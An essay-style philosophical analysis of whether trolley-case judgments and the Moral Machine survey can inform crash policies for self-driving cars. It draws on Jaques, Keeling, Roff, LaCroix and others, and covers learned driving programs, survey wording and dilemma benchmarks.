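Even if programming a car is a policy choice, judgments about single crashes might still help people make it. Programmers could turn a verdict about one crash directly into a rule, or they could treat it as evidence for a moral principle and use that principle to compare rules. Jaques argues mainly against the first approach. Most defenders of trolley cases were answering other critics and don't mention her, but what they say about principles is also relevant to her paper.

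### From cases to principles

Applying a verdict about a single case to a policy can go wrong even when the verdict is right. In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2022) assumes for the sake of argument that one should divert a trolley from five people to one, but still concludes that a self-driving car should not swerve around someone in its path if this would put others at risk, because of how moral and legal responsibilities are divided on the road.

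Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends using cases as evidence for principles. He grants for the sake of argument that self-driving cars will never face a trolley case, and compares such cases to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law describes many real gases fairly well. Similarly, Keeling thinks trolley cases can show which features of an act make it right or wrong, and that those features should also matter in messier situations.

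In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake, in which case the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist and kill only him. Keeling presumes that braking is permissible. If so, minimising harm can't be all that matters, because then the car would have to hit the motorcyclist. A judgment about this one crash therefore counts against a general rule.

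Jaques could reply that Keeling's verdict may fail as a policy. If such skids were common, a rule of hitting the motorcyclist would save several pedestrians for each rider it killed, and most people walk more often than they ride motorcycles. But riders would bear all of the harm. Whether the rule is acceptable depends on both the pattern of deaths and whether it is wrong to kill one person to protect others. The single case was meant to test only the second.

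Cases can also suggest principles. Keeling's example is Frances Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm, which allows an event to kill one person if the same event saves a larger number, but not if the killing is merely a means to saving them. The principle permits turning the trolley but not pushing the man off the footbridge. Keeling doesn't defend it, but he thinks engineers and philosophers should consider principles like it when they design a car together.

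He gives a similar answer to Nyholm and Smids, who had objected that trolley cases leave out risk. On the standard theory of decisions under risk, the car should choose the action with the highest value of

Σ cr(ωᵢ) u(xᵢ),

where cr(ωᵢ) is how likely the car takes a possible situation to be, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of what the action would lead to in that situation. Keeling thinks trolley cases help only with u. Risk makes the calculation harder, but people still have to decide what is valuable before they can calculate its expected amount.

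The formula has more trouble with repetition. Suppose u counts every death equally and a car must repeatedly hit either an old person or a young one. Both options score the same in every crash, so a program that always hits the old person ties with one that tosses a coin. Applied crash by crash, the formula misses the difference Jaques cares about. But Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough that the formula can be applied to whole programs, with a year of traffic as the outcome. Single cases could then help settle whether killing is worse than letting die, but we would still need a separate judgment about how bad it is for one group to bear all the deaths.

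### Distrusting reactions to crashes

Philosophers have pointed out at least eight differences between trolley cases and car crashes. Besides the differences Nyholm and Smids described, they note that other road users react to what cars do, that the same choice recurs, and that the car's passengers may be hurt, whereas the bystander at the switch is safe. Jaques's examples depend on the first two of these.

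A trolley case and a crash will almost never match in every relevant respect, so we can't conclude that killing one to save five is wrong in a particular crash just because it is wrong in a particular trolley case. But these differences don't rule out applying the same principles to both. If it matters whether someone intends a harm or merely foresees it, it presumably still matters when the harm is uncertain.

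However, trolley cases may not have revealed any good principles. Joshua Greene found that most people condemn pushing the man off the footbridge, but a majority accept using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor onto the track. It is hard to see what moral difference the trapdoor could make. Shelly Kagan suspects that any principle matching all our reactions to trolley cases would be full of distinctions that seem irrelevant. If our reactions are this erratic, we should probably also distrust our reactions to imagined car crashes, which are very similar to trolley cases, and rely on more general judgments instead.

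Jaques would agree with pessimists about trolley cases that policy should not be based on reactions to the Moral Machine's pictures, but for a different reason. She allows that an answer "might be fine in an individual case" and still not generalise, while the pessimists doubt the answer even for that one crash.

General judgments don't necessarily lead to Jaques's conclusions, either. For example, it is plausible that killing fewer people is better than killing more, that a human life is worth more than an animal's, and that hitting someone who crosses on a red light is more acceptable than hitting someone who crosses legally. The first two match strong preferences of the survey's users, and the third is close to the rule that Jaques calls a death penalty for jaywalking. Even if general judgments only summarize many reactions to cases, most of those cases would come from ordinary life, and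 the odd results about trolleys give little reason to distrust our reactions to them.

### Jaques's own use of cases

Jaques herself relies on judgments about single cases. To reject the survey's ranking by social value, she asks whether we should kill a homeless veteran to save a "draft-dodging real estate bro". She expects readers to say no and uses that answer as a counterexample, much as Keeling uses the motorcyclist case.

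Jaques reaches her verdicts on crash rules less directly. She imagines a supermarket car park, stipulates the outcomes, and expects readers to find the scene unacceptable. The scene shows life under a rule instead of one crash, so it is consistent with her objection to the Moral Machine. But anyone who distrusts reactions to imagined crashes should be a little wary of reactions to the car park too. Her argument about jaywalking starts from the general judgment that nobody deserves to die for a small wrong.

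Structural analysis can help predict who would gain and lose from a rule, but deciding which patterns are unjust requires a standard. Jaques takes hers from ideas about equality, rights and desert, which philosophers often test on single cases.

Nyholm recommends using the trolley comparison alongside legal reasoning and other approaches, rather than relying on it alone or ignoring it. The comparison might be directly useful, as Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White think. They draw on Foot and Thomson to distinguish people involved in a traffic situation from people who are not. Even if it is not directly useful, Nyholm argues, it is at least indirectly useful, because explaining how crashes differ from trolley cases shows what matters in crashes.

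Trolley cases can be indirectly useful. Jaques, for example, arrives at her question about patterns by explaining what the survey leaves out. But this is a weak defence of trolley cases, because any misleading comparison is useful in that way once someone sees what is wrong with it.

### Public opinion and the two-car example

The survey's makers usually claim less for public opinion than Jaques suggests. In *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, one of them warns that the results are not meant to instruct programmers or regulators, because the public can be ill-informed and biased. In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, also published in Behavioral Scientist, team members call the proper role of crowdsourced ethics "modest yet valuable".

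The team's main argument is that people will die needlessly if self-driving cars become much safer than human drivers but the public refuses to use them. In a passage that Nyholm quotes, they write that even if ethicists agreed on how cars should crash, the ethicists' work "would be useless if citizens were to disagree" and kept their old cars.

However, what people want for themselves may be a poor guide to which policies they will accept. The same researchers found that people want their own car to protect its passengers but want other people's cars to minimise total harm. In 2016 Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes said that the company's self-driving cars would put the people inside first. This matched what people want from their own cars, but Nyholm reports that there was an outcry and that von Hugo retracted the statement.

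The first Behavioral Scientist article also gives an example very close to structural analysis. A car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right moves slightly away from the truck, which shifts a small risk onto the cyclist. Suppose that after millions of miles, 80% of the people killed in crashes involving model A are cyclists and 20% are its own passengers, while for model B the shares are reversed. The author asks which model is more acceptable, and says that such dilemmas underlie the abstract trolley scenarios.

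Jaques asks nearly the same question, but the Moral Machine's users never saw it. They chose between killing one group and killing another, so they couldn't say that 80% of deaths was too high a share for one group or that an even split would be fair. Shares also omit the total number of deaths. If model A kills eight cyclists and two passengers per billion miles, and model B kills four cyclists and 16 passengers, then B is safer for cyclists but kills twice as many people.

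In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues concede that real accidents offer more than two options, but defend their simple dilemmas by arguing that realistic scenarios would make it hard to separate the effects of different factors. Mind Matters (2020), which quotes the passage, calls this an "E for Effort" fallacy. Their argument is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it doesn't show that the answers can guide a policy.

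Some members of the team did try to turn the answers into decisions. LaCroix (2022) points out in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that Awad, Dsouza and Iyad Rahwan co-wrote a 2018 paper with Noothigattu and others that proposed a "voting-based system for ethical decision making". The system would automate decisions by aggregating people's opinions on dilemmas, without first settling which moral principles are true. This is hard to reconcile with the warning not to use the preferences as instructions, and it is the step Jaques objects to most.

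Voting can also make a preference harsher. The survey's users spared the younger group about three times out of four. Cars programmed to follow the majority whenever age was the only difference would spare the young every time, while cars programmed to draw one user's answer at random for each crash would spare the old about a quarter of the time. The same single-case judgments can therefore produce very different policies, and nobody asked the users which policy they wanted.

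Keeling thinks public acceptance may be necessary for a good rule but isn't sufficient, because a society could agree on an immoral rule. He adds that most people accept laws against theft and murder even though the case for those laws is partly moral, so a moral argument about cars need not alienate the public.

Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, separate morality from policy more sharply. In their view, a driver who asks "what shall I do?" about other people's interests faces a moral question, while citizens who ask what "we" should do about our ends and means face a political one. Choosing rules for all vehicles is a political question, and a good rule promotes the ends a community has chosen. On this account, Jaques is right that programming is a policy choice but wrong to settle it by appealing to moral equality, unless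 the community has made equality one of its ends. She could fairly answer that this leaves minorities unprotected if the majority doesn't care about their safety.

### Cars without a crash rule

Jaques writes as if somebody chooses a crash rule and puts it into the car. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, expected self-driving cars to use a partially observed Markov decision process instead. The car can't observe everything around it, so it works from a belief, a set of probabilities about the state of the road. It takes an action, receives a reward signal and updates its belief. In this technical sense, a policy π assigns an action a = π(b) to every belief b, and the best policy has the highest expected reward over time.

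Roff gives the example of being tired while she has a paper to finish. A nap would reward her immediately, but she will get more sleep overall if she drinks a coffee, finishes the paper and goes to bed early. The best policy therefore depends on a sequence of decisions, while a trolley case contains only one. Roff also quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who observed in 2012 that readers of such cases are seldom asked to consider applying their answer to a large number of cases. Jaques makes much the same complaint.

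Roff argues that a car would need hundreds or perhaps thousands of practice crashes to learn how to respond to a trolley-like crash, and that somebody would have to specify the right response. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon let a drone crash more than 11,500 times to teach it simple navigation. Roff would rather examine the objectives that engineers give their cars and how they trade those objectives off against each other.

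Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, compare machine learning to training a dog. A trainer gets a dog to sit by rewarding it for sitting, not by wiring its brain. Programmers choose examples and mark the desirable responses, and the learning algorithm produces the program. Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to train the car only on ordinary driving. The other wants to include many unavoidable crashes so that the car will do the right thing in them. But this might make the car worse at ordinary driving and so cause more crashes.

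Suppose, using invented numbers, that cars trained only on ordinary driving have ten unavoidable crashes a year and hit five people instead of one each time, killing 50. Cars trained heavily on crashes always hit the one person, but they have 100 such crashes a year and kill 100. The first group kills half as many people, even though hitting the five is the wrong choice in every crash.

This is a better argument against programming cars to follow verdicts about single crashes than any of Jaques's own examples, because the verdict is correct and following it still makes things worse. But it also supports Keeling. The programmers choose the safer training by applying the principle that they should save more lives, and Basl and Behrends allow that a trolley case could be the programmers' evidence for that principle.

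A fleet can have a policy without an explicit crash rule. If all the cars run the same trained program, they will respond the same way to the same inputs, and their responses will form a pattern. Waymo's cars, for example, drove past stopped school buses although nobody at the company wanted them to. Leaving crashes out of the training data is also a choice about every car, even though it doesn't specify whom to hit.

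A learned program changes how people can examine the policy. Jaques states a rule and imagines it applied generally, but a learned program may have no rule that anyone can state. Testers would have to run the car through many simulated crashes and count who gets hit, or wait for records like those in the two-car example. Leaving crashes out of the training would not produce the chance-based rule that Jaques favours, because an untrained response isn't a fair lottery. The car might consistently steer towards people whom its sensors detect poorly.

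Keeling accepts part of this objection. Derek Leben proposed an algorithm that picks the action giving the worst-off person the best chance of survival. Keeling thinks cars can't use such algorithms, because they won't know everyone's chances and engineers don't build them to follow explicit rules like this. But engineers can still use an account of what makes an action right to choose the training data and judge the results, even if the car doesn't follow that account as a procedure.

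### How the question is worded

Some of the survey's results may come from its format. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran several studies in which people could also answer that cars should treat both groups equally. They concluded that the trolley-type format, which lacked that option, produced the apparent wish to treat lives unequally.

The survey team replied that its website had already let users express a preference for equality. Users who agreed to answer further questions saw nine sliders, one for each factor. On the age slider, for example, they could move the marker towards the baby or the elderly person, or leave it in the middle. The team considered this essentially the same method as Bigman and Gray's, which used a three-point scale.

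The dispute supports Jaques's complaint that a forced choice invites people to express a bias, but it doesn't test her main argument, because the sliders differ from the pictures in two ways at once. They allow a neutral answer, and they ask for a general priority instead of a verdict on one crash. A direct test would give everyone the same victims and the same option of equal treatment, then ask half the participants about one crash and the other half about software for every car. If Jaques is right about what the pictures hide, fewer of those asked about software should favour the young. If both groups answered alike, her logical point would stand, but the Moral Machine's focus on single crashes would have misled people less than she thinks.

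### Dilemmas as benchmarks

Computer scientists sometimes use dilemmas as benchmarks, which combine a dataset with a measure of how well a program performs on it. If the dataset is people's answers to the Moral Machine, a program scores well by agreeing with the majority. LaCroix objects that this measures agreement with people rather than whether the program acts ethically. He thinks dilemmas have no right answers by design, and that philosophers use them to find out what explains our intuitions. The claim that they have no right answers seems too strong for a choice between a baby and a cat, but his point about measurement doesn't depend on it. That point applies equally to language models. A high score would show that a model's answers match popular verdicts on single crashes, but very little about what would happen if thousands of cars followed them.
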